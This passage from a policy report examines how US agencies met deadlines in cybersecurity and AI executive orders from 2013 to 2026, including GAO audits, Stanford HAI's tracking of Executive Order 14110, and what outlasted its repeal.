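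### Pressure without a judge

For most executive deadlines, the strongest pressure comes from White House staff. They can demand an explanation from an agency head, and OMB can hold back an instalment of the agency's money, which is the closest thing a president has to a way of forcing compliance. But they all work for the president, who can let a deadline pass without comment or revoke the order.

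Congress can write letters, call officials to hearings and threaten to cut budgets. It can also pay for more staff, which neither a court nor the White House can do on its own. But members may be less interested in a deadline they did not write, especially if the president belongs to the other party and they never wanted the task done.

GAO can investigate and publish its findings, but it can't order an agency to act, and most agencies were slow to follow its 2023 recommendations on AI. Reporters and outside trackers can embarrass officials, and Wu lists bad press and career damage among the consequences of missing a deadline. But they mostly have to rely on what agencies publish, so a late strategy is much easier for them to spot than an understaffed testing team.

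## Cybersecurity orders with deadlines, 2013 to 2025

The closest precedents for the AI orders are in computer security. Since 2013, presidents have repeatedly set agencies deadlines of weeks or months for technical security work. Auditors and private companies have measured some of the results on the agencies' own networks, so there is evidence about what happened after the documents appeared.

### A framework written in a year

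President Obama signed Executive Order 13636 on 12 February 2013, after Congress failed to pass a law on protecting power grids and other critical infrastructure from cyberattack. In the order, he directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency, to write a Cybersecurity Framework that companies could use to manage their risks. He gave NIST 240 days to publish a preliminary version and a year for the final one.

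The White House summary *Executive Order 13636* explains that NIST had to work with the private sector and build the framework from existing voluntary standards and industry practices. The deadline was fairly realistic because NIST had to select and organise material more than invent it. NIST asked for written comments, held public workshops and published the framework on 12 February 2014, the day it was due.

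*The 2013 Cybersecurity Executive Order* (Congressional Research Service, 2014) describes reactions to the order as mostly optimistic. Critics thought that it added little to existing processes, might make legislation less likely, or could lead agencies to regulate companies more under their existing powers. The worry about legislation faded within days of the report, when Obama signed the Cybersecurity Enhancement Act, which permanently gave NIST the job of developing voluntary standards of this kind with industry.

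Private adoption of the framework is hard to count because companies could ignore it and did not have to tell anyone what they had decided. Adoption inside the government is easier to trace. In May 2017 President Trump signed an order, the White House's *Strengthening the Cybersecurity of Federal Networks and Critical Infrastructure* (2017), that required each agency to describe its plan for implementing the framework. Agency heads had 90 days to report, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Executive Order Addresses Federal Network and Infrastructure Cybersecurity Issues*. Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside agencies, organised their yearly security ratings around the framework's main functions, such as detecting an attack and responding to it. NIST revised the framework in 2018 and 2024.

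The framework has outlasted three changes of president, probably because it suited the agency that wrote it. NIST employed people to write security standards both before and after the order, so keeping the framework current required no new budget. Companies recognised their own practices in it and faced no new duties, so few people had a reason to ask a new president to scrap it.

The same features make the framework's effect on security hard to establish, because an organisation can describe its work in the framework's terms without making its computers more secure. The order left behind a method and an institution that maintains it, which is more than most deadlines achieve, but the framework's survival doesn't show that it prevented attacks.

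### Forty-nine of 55 requirements

President Biden's Executive Order 14028 of 12 May 2021 was much larger. It followed the discovery that attackers had hidden code in updates for Orion, SolarWinds' network management program. Nearly 18,000 customers received a compromised update, and the attackers got into several federal agencies.

GAO's *Implementation of Executive Order Requirements Is Essential to Address Key Actions* (2024) identified 115 provisions in the order. Every task with a date was due by May 2022. GAO assessed the 55 requirements that involved leading or overseeing other agencies. Nearly all were the work of NIST, OMB and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security. By March 2024 these agencies had fully completed 49 requirements and partly completed five, and one did not apply. GAO counted a requirement as complete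 even if the work was finished late.

Many of the 49 produced guidance, procedures or recommended contract language. All eight requirements in the section on modernising federal security were complete, but four began with OMB or CISA receiving information from other agencies. CISA could complete one of these by receiving a written explanation from each agency that had missed the deadline for fully adopting encryption and multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity at login).

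Three of the five unfinished requirements were about money. OMB had to analyse what better sharing of threat information would cost, and work with agencies on the resources they needed to detect attacks and keep logs. OMB staff told GAO that they had discussed costs with agencies one by one, but couldn't produce the cost analysis. All three of GAO's recommendations on these requirements were still open in November 2024.

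### Event logs by August 2023

An event log records what happens on a computer system, including who logged in and which files they opened. Investigators need logs to work out how an intruder got in and what they took. Following the order, OMB issued a memorandum on 27 August 2021 that set four tiers of logging, numbered 0 to 3. Agencies had a year to reach tier 1 and two years to reach tier 3, the full standard.

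GAO's *Federal Agencies Made Progress, but Need to Fully Implement Incident Response Requirements* (2023) found that only three of 23 civilian agencies had reached tier 3 by the two-year deadline. Three more were at tier 1, and 17 were at tier 0.

These scores understate what agencies had done, because a single system that fell short kept a whole agency in the lower tier. One official said his agency had met 98% of the requirements for tier 1 and was still at tier 0. But many agencies were a long way from the full standard. One collected 7 terabytes of log data a day and would have needed 70. Another estimated that meeting the standard would take over nine years unless it got more money for contractors. Officials at 17 agencies cited funding or resource problems, and several said that two years was too short to secure money for the staff, licences and tools.

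The deadline may have contributed little to the three agencies' success. Officials at two of them, the Department of Agriculture and the Small Business Administration, credited work that began before OMB issued its memorandum.

Agencies did better with another task from the same order, installing software that watches individual computers for signs of attack. By August 2023, 16 of the 23 reported that it covered at least 80% of their machines. Money for this task had arrived early. A 2021 law gave CISA $650 million for cybersecurity, of which CISA set aside $257 million to help agencies with this software and a related monitoring programme. Funding is a likely explanation for the gap but not a proven one, because the two tasks also differed in difficulty.

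GAO had told 19 agencies to finish the logging work and still listed all 19 recommendations as open in May 2026, when OMB abandoned the 2021 memorandum. OMB director Russell Vought (2026), in *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility*, wrote that the memorandum had improved agencies' basic capabilities, but some of its rules were neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies. His main example was storing vast amounts of data with no clear use. Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026) adds that the data became expensive to keep and that agencies needed new tools to make sense of it.

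Vought's replacement first requires CISA to publish a technical guide within 90 days. CISA did so on 20 August 2026, day 90, according to *CISA's Logging Reference Architecture Is Here and the Clock Just Started* by the contractor Sean Barmettler (2026). Agencies have 120 days from publication to reach a basic level of logging and 320 to reach an advanced one, so the deadlines are 18 December 2026 and 6 July 2027. The old memorandum lapsed immediately, which left agencies with no required logging level for almost seven months. CyberScoop's *White House charts new course for federal agencies and cybersecurity logging* (2026) reports that at least one analyst feared harmful results.

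The new scoring is fairer because agencies report the percentage of their systems at each level, so an agency that is 98% ready can show it. The timetable is harder to defend. Although the levels are not identical to the old tiers, agencies that said two years was too short now have less than one to reach the advanced level, and the memorandum provides no new money.

### What later orders kept and removed

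Executive Order 14028 also led OMB to tell agencies, from 2022, to collect a signed form, called an attestation, from companies that sold them software. In it, the company stated that it followed NIST's practices for developing software securely. An agency could easily confirm that it had the form, but would have found it much harder to tell whether the statement was true.

Four days before he left office in January 2025, Biden signed Executive Order 14144, which would have required companies to send CISA machine-readable attestations with supporting evidence for CISA to check. Trump's Executive Order 14306 removed those additions in June 2025 but kept NIST working on its secure development practices. The earlier requirement to submit attestations lasted until January 2026, when OMB withdrew it and let each agency decide whether to ask for the form.

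The 2021 order also created a Cyber Safety Review Board to investigate major incidents. In 2024, GAO rated six of the board's seven requirements complete. In January 2025, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members.

### Patching to a fixed date

On 3 November 2021 CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 22-01, *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*. This order from one agency to others has more legal force than most executive mandates because a statute, the Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA), requires civilian agencies to obey such directives. It set up a catalogue of software flaws that attackers were already using and required agencies to fix each one by a stated date. The Stack reported that agencies had two weeks to fix the first batch of flaws from 2021 and up to six months to fix older ones. The usual limit later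 became three weeks.

CISA officials Goldstein, Cardona and Beardsley explain in *KEV Catalog Reaches 1000* (2023) that the agency adds a flaw to the catalogue only if it has an identification number, credible evidence shows that attackers are exploiting it, and a fix or another effective protection exists. The last condition keeps impossible tasks off the list. The list is also short enough to act on. It passed 1,000 entries in 2023, whereas more than 25,000 new flaws came to light in 2022 alone.

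The share of listed flaws that stayed open for 45 days or more fell by 72% in federal agencies bound by the directive, and by 31% among state and local governments and infrastructure operators that had signed up for CISA's scanning service. The second group is a useful comparison because it could see the same public list and CISA scanned its systems too, but it had no duty to meet the deadlines. However, CISA was evaluating its own programme, and the two groups differ in budgets and staff, and probably in how many old flaws they started with.

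An outside estimate supports this. *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (Ben Edwards, 2024) used scans of more than a million organisations by Bitsight, a security ratings company. It found that agencies bound by the directive were 63% more likely than other organisations to fix a listed flaw by its deadline. Help Net Security's *Critical vulnerabilities take 4.5 months on average to remediate* reports what seems to be the same result as 56%. Organisations overall fixed only about 40% of listed flaws on time. If that rate also holds for the comparison group, federal agencies fixed roughly 62% to 65% on time and still missed about a third of their deadlines. The directive did not penalise them for missing deadlines, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

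Edwards also found that half of all listed flaws were fixed within 175 days, compared with 621 days for unlisted ones. That is weaker evidence for the directive, because listed flaws tend to be more dangerous and better known, so administrators might have hurried to fix them anyway. Dark Reading's *Does CISA's KEV Catalog Speed Up Remediation?* noted that listing made almost no difference to how quickly medium-severity flaws were fixed.

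Bitsight can examine only internet-facing systems, and it could detect only about a fifth of the flaws in the catalogue. An earlier directive, 19-02, already required federal agencies to fix serious flaws on such systems, so some of their lead may predate the catalogue. The figures also don't measure break-ins, and patching a flaw doesn't remove an intruder who has already exploited it.

CISA dealt with part of that last problem in June 2026, when it replaced both directives with a new one, 26-04. CISA (2026) announced that agencies must now, in some cases, check whether an attacker got in before they applied the patch. The shortest deadline is now three days, while less risky flaws can wait, according to HSToday's *CISA Issues New Directive*. The catalogue still helps determine how urgent a fix is. It has therefore survived a change of president, CISA staff keep it current, and it changes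 what administrators do day to day.

### Why yearly reviews earned a worse reputation

FISMA, the law behind those directives, has long had a reputation for producing paperwork. Congress passed it in 2002 and rewrote it in 2014. Agencies must run a security programme and report on it every year, and their inspectors general rate how well it works. Critics complained for years that agencies paid for thick files certifying that systems were secure, and that the files were out of date soon after signing. When GAO interviewed the security chiefs of six agencies for its 2024 report, the difficulties they raised still included a focus on compliance at the expense of resilience.

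Inspectors general rate agencies' security each year from 1 to 5, and a 4 means it is effective. In fiscal year 2022, 15 of the 23 agencies received a 4 or 5 for incident response. GAO's audit of logging, a narrower technical requirement, found that nine of those 15 were at tier 0 in August 2023, including the Justice Department, which had received a 5.

Both results could be accurate, because the rating covers all of incident response, including plans and training, the logging tiers were strict, and the results are about a year apart. But a reader who saw only the ratings would be unlikely to guess that most of these agencies lacked a complete set of their most important logs.

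The patching programme avoided much of this trouble because software can check whether a patch has been installed. A scanner contacts a server, identifies from the reply which version of a program it is running, and compares that version with a list of flawed ones. The scan is easy to repeat, and a well-written report from the agency doesn't change the result. A plan needs a person to judge whether it is any good, and that person usually knows less about the agency's systems than the plan's writer does.

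Automatic checking is only part of the explanation, because software can also measure how many machines send their logs to a central store, and most agencies still missed the logging deadline. Patching was easier because each flaw was a small, separate job with a known fix, and an agency could make progress every day with its existing staff. Full logging required agencies to buy storage and hire analysts, and measurement could only show that they had not done so.

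For AI orders, the logging case is probably the better guide, since testing a model for dangerous capabilities also takes specialist staff and computing. Few AI tasks have anything as easy to check as a version number. An official can run an automated AI test and get a score, but experts may still disagree about whether a low score means the model is safe.

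## The first AI orders, 2019 to 2022

President Trump signed the first American executive order devoted to AI, number 13859, on 11 February 2019. A second order and a law followed in December 2020. By late 2022 nearly all their deadlines had passed, and three Stanford University researchers tried to count how many of the required tasks agencies had completed.

### Two orders and a law

The executive order *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) dealt mostly with research, data and economic competition. OMB had 180 days to advise agencies on regulating AI, and agencies with regulatory powers then had another 180 days to send OMB their plans for following the advice. NIST had 180 days to plan the government's role in writing technical standards for AI. Other tasks, such as asking the public which federal data AI researchers needed, were due within 90 or 120 days.

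A White House committee coordinated the work, with no single official in charge, and its co-chairs were supposed to decide which agencies had to take part. Agencies had to budget an "appropriate" amount for AI research, but the order gave no figure. American Action Forum's *What's in the New Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence?* (2019), a think tank commentary published the next day, listed research and education spending among the big unsettled questions.

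Trump signed Executive Order 13960, *Promoting the Use of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2020), about seven weeks before he left office. It covered agencies' own use of AI outside defence and intelligence, and its nine principles included regular testing. Its main product was the AI use case inventory, an agency's public list of the AI systems it uses or plans to use. A council of agencies' chief information officers had 60 days to set the format, and each agency then had 180 days to prepare its list. Within another 120 days, agencies had to publish the list and plan how to fix or retire any system that broke the principles. They only had to "strive" to carry out those plans, "subject to existing resource levels". Each agency had 30 days to name a responsible official, who could be of any rank.

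Later that month Congress passed the AI in Government Act as part of a spending law. OMB had 270 days to issue guidance on how agencies buy and use AI. The Office of Personnel Management, which sets federal employment rules, had to create an AI job category and estimate how many AI staff each agency needed. The General Services Administration (GSA), which provides shared services to other agencies, had to set up an AI centre to help them. According to the copy of the law in the AGORA policy database, *AI in Government Act of 2020* (2020), GSA was to staff the centre as far as possible with its own employees and people on loan, and the section creating the centre would expire after five years.

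### Forty-five requirements, checked one by one

The researchers published their results in December 2022 as a Stanford HAI white paper, *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy*. *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, a later conference paper by Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023), describes the full method. The researchers read the three texts line by line and listed each instruction to a federal body, usually a phrase with "shall". They excluded one requirement that was not yet due, which left 45.

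They sorted the requirements into three types. "Time-boxed" requirements had a deadline and a definite product or outcome, while "open-ended" ones had a product or outcome but no deadline. "Ongoing" requirements, such as an instruction to consider AI a research priority, usually had neither.

In October and November 2022, the researchers searched public sources for evidence that agencies had done each task, and marked it as implemented, not implemented or unknown. They counted late work as implemented, and for tasks without a deadline they accepted strong public signs of progress. For example, the 2020 order required OMB to post a "roadmap" of its planned AI guidance. The researchers found a 2021 government data plan with four AI milestones, but they marked the roadmap as not implemented because the plan didn't mention the policy documents the order called for.

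The white paper reported that the researchers could verify less than 40% of the requirements. The conference paper's detailed results give a lower figure of 12 out of 45, or 27%.

| Requirements | Verified | Unknown | Not done | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 order, with a deadline | 5 | 5 | 1 | 11 |
| 2019 order, without | 4 | 8 | 0 | 12 |
| 2020 order, with a deadline | 2 | 7 | 2 | 11 |
| 2020 order, without | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
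| 2020 act, with a deadline | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 2020 act, without | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| All with a deadline | 7 | 12 | 7 | 26 |
| All without | 5 | 14 | 0 | 19 |

The researchers verified that agencies had completed 27% of tasks with a deadline and 26% of tasks without one. In the two orders alone, the dated tasks did slightly better, at 7 of 22 against 4 of 17. The comparison is rough, because the numbers are small and the researchers judged dated and undated tasks by different tests, but it gives little sign that a deadline made agencies much more likely to finish. Deadlines did make failure easier to prove, since all seven tasks marked as not done had one.

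NIST published its standards plan in August 2019, the month it was due. This kind of work was familiar to NIST, as the cybersecurity framework had been. OMB's guidance on regulating AI was due the same month but did not come out until November 2020. One verified task brought in people as well as producing documents. A federal fellowship programme set up an AI track to attract outside experts for a period of government work.

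The government met none of the act's four deadlines. OMB had not issued its guidance, so agencies had not published the plans that depended on it. The Office of Personnel Management had missed both of its workforce deadlines, including the one for estimating how many AI staff agencies needed. That estimate would have given the government a basic measure of its capacity.

### Agency plans and the first inventories

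Lawrence and colleagues looked more closely at two tasks that many agencies shared. For each agency, they looked for the document at the web address where it was supposed to be, through a general web search, on the agency's own search page and on the government's AI website. They wanted to know what a member of the public could find without much effort.

The plans for regulating AI were due in May 2021. Five (12%) of the 41 agencies that probably had to write one had published it by November 2022. The Department of Energy's plan had "None" in every section. The Department of Health and Human Services listed 11 relevant laws, 12 priority uses of AI and four planned regulatory actions. It had already been working on an AI strategy, which probably explains much of the difference. The Department of Transportation, which oversees aviation and car safety, had published no plan.

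The result for inventories depends on which agencies are counted. The researchers began with 220 agencies and sub-agencies, of which 168 (76%) had no inventory and no entry in a parent department's. When they grouped sub-agencies with their parents, 61 of 78 (78%) had none. Many of these bodies may have had no AI to list, and nobody had told them whether to publish an empty inventory. So the researchers also looked at 49 agencies and sub-agencies where an earlier survey had found AI in use or under consideration. By this measure, the fairest of the three, 23 (47%) had no inventory.

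Some published inventories left out well-known systems. Customs and Border Protection had a public website about the facial recognition it uses on travellers, but the system was missing from its department's list. The housing department reported no AI, despite strong evidence that it used some. Other entries were useful. The immigration service estimated that one model could catch 98% of fingerprint submissions that would otherwise be rejected, but would require retaking prints in 11% of encounters. Most entries did not give readers enough information to weigh such a trade-off.

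Late guidance had also pushed back the agencies' deadlines. The Chief Information Officers Council was due to set the inventory format by February 2021 but did not do so until that autumn, and the agencies' 180 days began only then. The agencies' regulatory plans were also due later because OMB issued its guidance late.

### What a missing document can prove

The study's main limit is that it relied on public evidence. An agency may have done a task without announcing it, and some tasks required no announcement. For example, the 2019 order called for an action plan to protect America's lead in AI and let officials classify it. If agencies completed all 26 tasks whose status is unknown, the overall completion rate would be 84% instead of 27%. For tasks with deadlines, the range is 27% to 73%. Atherley's 47% for Congress's rulemaking deadlines falls inside that range, so agencies could have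 done better or considerably worse on the AI tasks, even with late work counted as done.

The order told agencies only to submit their regulatory plans to OMB, and OMB added the requirement to post them online. An agency that submitted its plan but did not post it would look the same in the online record as one that never wrote a plan.

Lawrence and colleagues acknowledged this limit but argued that the results still showed how open the government was about its AI work, and that their trouble finding documents was itself informative. This argument works well for the inventories, which were supposed to inform the public, but is much weaker for internal tasks, where the lack of a public record may mean nothing.

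A published inventory also does not show that anyone acted on it. The order required agencies to fix or retire AI systems that broke its principles, which was its best test of whether they acted, but the researchers could not tell whether agencies had planned to do so. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), a paper on AI governance, notes that studies of this kind have largely examined one type of output or one stage of implementation.

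Lawrence and colleagues record no rebuttal from officials. They had asked a member of the White House committee which agencies had to write regulatory plans, but received no answer. After the white paper appeared, at least eight agencies, including the Treasury and the Department of Education, posted an inventory or an explanation. Stanford HAI's *Tracking the U.S. AI Executive Order* links the new filings to the white paper's publicity. Congress also wrote the inventory requirement into law at about the same time, which may have mattered as much. The researchers welcomed the filings but warned that formal compliance was not the goal.

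### Which explanations the data can separate

Lawrence and colleagues blamed a shortage of expertise, staff and committed leadership, made worse by vague instructions. They also acknowledged that agencies might take an order less seriously if they doubted it would last, particularly if the president who issued it was about to leave office.

Vague instructions were a problem. Nobody published a list of the agencies that had to write regulatory plans, and the definition of AI was broad enough for officials to disagree about what belonged in an inventory. But under the AI in Government Act, named offices missed every deadline even though Congress had given them specific products to deliver by fixed dates, so vagueness can't explain those failures.

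The change of president fits the pattern better. All seven tasks marked as not done fell due after Biden took office in January 2021, while five of the seven dated tasks that the researchers could verify fell due in 2019. However, the later tasks included the plans and inventories that agencies had to post online, so failure was easier to spot. OMB was also more than a year late with its regulatory advice under Trump, who had ordered it. Biden's administration did not drop the inventories, since the council issued the format for them under Biden, and a change of president doesn't release an agency from a statute.

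Leadership and resources are the hardest to tell apart. Of the 22 agencies subject to both the 2020 order and a 1990 law that gave OMB more authority over their financial management, 17 had published an inventory or reported no AI uses. None of the other 56 parent agencies had. That could mean pressure from OMB helped, but these 22 include nearly all the big departments, which also have more staff and more AI to report. The researchers recorded who was responsible for each task but not the staff or money available for it, so their data are consistent with a lack of capacity but don't measure it.

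Some agencies may also have had their own reasons to comply. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, which runs the weather service, supplied 36 of the Commerce Department's 49 entries. Lawrence and colleagues suggest it might have been showing the public why its AI work deserved more funding, which it later received.

### What reformers asked for, and what the 2023 order included

The study recommended clearer mandates that specify which agencies they cover, what counts as AI and what a missing response means. It also recommended more money from Congress for technical expertise, and senior officials with responsibility for the work. Ho (2023) presented the findings to a Senate committee in May, describing "a critical gap in leadership, strategic planning, and capacity".

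In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which responded most directly to the request for senior officials by leading to a requirement that every agency name a chief AI officer. The order also started a government-wide effort to hire AI specialists. OMB's March 2024 guidance under the order addressed missing responses by requiring each agency to publish either a compliance plan or a written statement that it did not use AI. The Stanford team adapted its method to track the order's 150 requirements.

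Filing improved. A follow-up by Stanford's RegLab research group found that 86% of the largest agencies had submitted a plan or statement by October 2024, compared with the 12% that had published regulatory plans under the 2019 order. The two figures cover different groups of agencies, and the new rules changed several things at once, so we can't tell from them which change helped most. Money probably wasn't the main cause, since 65% of agencies had not specifically requested AI money in their 2025 budgets.

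## The 150 requirements of the 2023 AI order, and what outlasted its repeal

President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (White House, 2023) on 30 October 2023, and President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. It set far more deadlines than any earlier AI order. It called for "robust, reliable, repeatable, and standardized evaluations of AI systems" and for an increase in the government's "internal capacity to regulate, govern, and support responsible use of AI". Since building capacity was one of the order's stated aims, it is fair to judge the results by it.

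### Documents first, duties later

Stanford HAI's *By the Numbers* (2023), published about two weeks after the order, counted 150 requirements led by more than 50 federal bodies. The White House and its offices had 25, including 12 for OMB, and the Commerce Department had 24. The largest group by topic, with 21 requirements, dealt with hiring AI specialists. Agencies needed these specialists for many of the other tasks, which were due at about the same time.

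Of the 150 requirements, 108 (72%) had a deadline, and 94% of those deadlines fell within a year. In the section on safety and security, 90% of the requirements had a deadline. Stanford HAI suggested that the deadlines were short because agencies had already started some of the work and a new president might revoke the order.

Several deadlines depended on when another agency finished its work. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) had 180 days to write a framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA. Agencies that fund biology research then had another 180 days to require their grantees to buy only from suppliers that followed it. During that second period, the Department of Homeland Security had to work out how to test whether the screening worked.

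Another chain of deadlines covered the labelling of AI-generated content. The Commerce Department's report was due on day 240, its guidance up to 180 days later, and OMB's instructions to agencies up to 180 days after that, possibly as late as 21 June 2025. The duties came after the documents, which makes sense because a problem should be studied before rules are imposed on it, but any step due after inauguration day depended on who won the election.

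Biden also dealt with a weakness of the 2019 order, which had put no single official in charge. He created a White House AI Council of senior officials from across the government, and his deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, convened it. Officials said the council met every four to six weeks. The White House published fact sheets on the agencies' progress after 90, 180 and 270 days, with others in between and on the first anniversary.

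### Three counts of the finished tasks

The White House's day-90 fact sheet, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024), announced that agencies had finished every task due by then. In April, the White House made the same claim about the 180-day tasks in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions* (2024). By the first anniversary, according to its *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024), agencies had completed "more than one hundred" tasks, all on schedule. That total fits Stanford's count, since 94% of 108 is about 102.

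Stanford HAI checked these claims line by line in a public spreadsheet. It marked a requirement as implemented only if it found enough public evidence apart from the White House fact sheets. "In progress" meant that an agency had done part of the task, that the extent of its progress was unclear, or that the task needed continuing work. The rest were "not verifiably implemented". Stanford HAI published the 90-day results in *Transparency of AI EO Implementation* (2024) and the 180-day results later.

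| Tasks due within | Claimed complete | Verified | In progress | No conclusive evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 21 | 11 (52%) | 8 (38%) | 2 (10%) |
| 180 days | 69 | 49 (71%) | 11 (16%) | 9 (13%) |

The second row includes the tasks in the first. The deadline for the second row was 27 April 2024, but Stanford looked for evidence until the end of May and last updated its verdicts on 18 June. The 49 verified tasks may therefore include some that agencies finished late, so the figure doesn't confirm the White House's claim that everything was on schedule.

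The headline figure also depends on whether tasks in progress are counted. In February 2024, Stanford HAI reported a 90% success rate by adding the eight tasks in progress to the 11 it had verified. By the same rule, the 180-day figure would be 60 of 69, or 87%. *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI*, Stanford HAI's overview from after the repeal, gives the stricter 52% and 71% as its headline figures.

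Even the stricter figure is much higher than the 27% of requirements that much the same team could verify for the earlier AI orders and the 2020 law. The researchers had checked those requirements one to three years after most of the deadlines, whereas this time they checked within weeks. Some of the improvement probably came from better publicity, since the researchers knew from the fact sheets what to search for.

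The third count, GAO's *Agencies Are Implementing Management and Personnel Requirements* (2024), covers only 13 requirements. All were due by the end of March 2024, affected management or hiring across the government, and had clear deliverables. GAO found that agencies had fully implemented all 13 by June. Seven concerned hiring and pay, and none required anyone to test an AI model. One requirement, to establish the White House AI Council, was met the day Biden signed the order because the order itself created the council.

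### Why the counts differ

The White House, GAO and Stanford based their counts on different evidence. The White House relied on what agencies reported, GAO could read internal documents and interview officials, and Stanford had only public information. For instance, the Labor Department had to send the president a report on how agencies could support workers who lose their jobs to AI, but the order did not require the department to publish it. The White House said the department had submitted the report. Stanford could not find it or any independent sign of it.

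Agencies sometimes had good reason not to publish their work. Nine of them had to assess how AI might endanger power grids, banks and other critical infrastructure. The White House counted the assessments as done in January 2024, but Stanford still listed them as in progress because only the Department of Energy had published a summary. Stanford acknowledged that full disclosure could expose weaknesses to attackers.

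That excuse doesn't explain all the missing proof. Five of the nine tasks without proof were about immigration, including a programme to attract AI experts from abroad. For three of those five, Stanford HAI found no specific statement from either the White House or the responsible department, although the blanket claim of success included them.

The wording of a task also affected how easily an agency could finish it. Biden gave the board that runs a federal technology fund 30 days to "consider" giving priority to AI projects. Officials told GAO that the board had considered this verbally at two meetings in November 2023, and GAO marked the task as fully implemented. The fund did invite AI proposals the following February, and six agencies had applied by June, but the board would have completed the task even if it had decided against the idea. The State Department also had to "consider" updating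 a list of skills that affects some visas. The White House counted this as done because the department had "evaluated steps", but Stanford found no evidence that it had done so.

Another task gave the Defense Department 120 days to sign a contract with the National Academies, which advise the government on science, for a study of AI and biological risks. The White House marked the task complete once the department had signed. Stanford marked it in progress because the academies were still choosing the committee, which did not meet until June. Both verdicts are defensible because the order sets a single deadline in a sentence that covers both the contract and the study. The academies published the study in March 2025, after the order had been repealed.

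A few of the White House's claims are harder to defend. The order gave the Defense Department 180 days to "complete" a pilot project that used AI to find flaws in government software. In its April fact sheet, the White House reported that the department had "made progress on a pilot", yet announced that every 180-day task was complete.

One of the tasks GAO examined required the General Services Administration (GSA) to issue a framework by 28 January 2024 for deciding which AI products should go first in the security review of cloud services. GSA issued it on 27 June, five months late. GAO still counted the task as fully implemented because it judged only whether the work existed. FedScoop then reported that agencies had completed all 13 tasks by the March deadline, which GAO's dates contradict. The White House had announced in January that every 90-day task was finished, but it may have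 been counting a draft of the framework that GSA had released by then.

Stanford's judgments could be generous too. The Labor Department had to publish principles for employers that included the risk of job losses from AI. Stanford accepted a web page of questions and answers, while noting that it did not mention job losses. Stanford was strict about an immigration guide, which it marked as in progress because it could find no easy way to read the guide in several languages. A different team could reasonably have counted a few more or fewer tasks as complete.

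For these reasons, the counts conflict less than they seem to. Agencies had probably acted on nearly all of the 69 tasks by June 2024, and had fully completed at least two thirds. None of the three counts measured the quality of the work or whether anyone used it.

### What became of five outputs

Trump revoked the order within hours of taking office. Aona AI's *US Executive Order 14110*, a software vendor's reference page, identifies the provision as section 2(ggg) of Executive Order 14148. The revocation left agencies' published guidance and new staff in place, and three days later Trump ordered a review of the earlier work. Whether each output lasted then depended on what supported it besides the order.

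NIST's guidance on generative AI, the kind that produces text, images and other content, built on work that began before the order. The guidance describes the main risks and suggests ways to manage them, as a companion to the general AI Risk Management Framework that NIST published in January 2023. NIST had convened a public working group on generative AI months before Biden signed the order. It published a draft on 29 April 2024, took comments for about five weeks, and issued the final version on 26 July, the day it was due. NIST changed the document substantially in that time, cutting the number of suggested actions from more than 400 to just over 200.

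The use of NIST's generative AI guidance is difficult to trace because companies can follow or ignore it without telling anyone. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) described the broader framework behind the guidance as widely adopted but gave no figures. The State Department based its own advice on AI and human rights on that framework. NIST did not withdraw the guidance when Trump revoked the order, but the new administration used its AI Action Plan of July 2025 to tell NIST to revise the framework and remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change.

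The reporting duty on AI developers came closer to giving officials a new power. Biden based it on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, for example by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. Until the department set its own threshold, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Companies had to report their training plans, how they protected the finished model from theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for dangerous behaviour.

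The White House said companies had sent the department test results, training plans and details of their computing clusters. It did not say which companies had reported or what officials did with the information. On 11 September 2024, the department proposed a rule to require the reports quarterly and gave the public 30 days to comment. It had not finalized the rule when Trump took office. Biden's instruction to collect the reports then lapsed, and the quarterly requirement never took effect.

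The order required the first reports within 90 days but set no deadline for a permanent rule. It left the department to define the lasting thresholds, and the proposal took more than ten months. A final rule would have been harder to remove than the order, because an agency normally has to propose a repeal and take comments on it. An early deadline for the rule might have helped, although a new president could have declined to enforce it.

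The DNA screening framework was meant to stop people from ordering the genetic material for a dangerous virus or toxin. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each request with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. OSTP issued the framework on 29 April 2024. The executive order did not require OSTP to consult the public first, though NIST had begun working with industry and universities on the technical details in February.

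The framework itself only encouraged suppliers to screen. The funding requirement was supposed to put pressure on them, because university laboratories that depend on federal grants would have had to avoid suppliers that did not screen. In April 2024 the White House said that agencies would impose the requirement 180 days after the framework, which meant late October. By October it promised only that they would do so "starting in 2025". The White House could still claim to be on schedule, because the order gave agencies until October to establish the requirement but did not clearly make them put it into effect by then.

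Grantees were due to start complying on 26 April 2025. On 5 May, Trump ordered OSTP to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, so the requirement had been in force for nine days at most. OSTP missed the new deadline of 3 August, which left a gap in a policy that both presidents said they supported. In its AI Action Plan, published a few weeks before that deadline, the Trump administration had called for federally funded institutions to use suppliers that screen.

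The hiring campaign, which the White House called the AI Talent Surge, brought in staff rather than producing documents. The Office of Personnel Management let agencies hire AI specialists without the usual competitive procedures, and agencies shared lists of qualified candidates. By February 2024, four recruitment programmes had received about 2,300 applications through a government web page. The White House counted over 150 hires by April, over 200 by July and over 250 by October. By October, Homeland Security had filled just over 30 of the 50 places in its new AI Corps.

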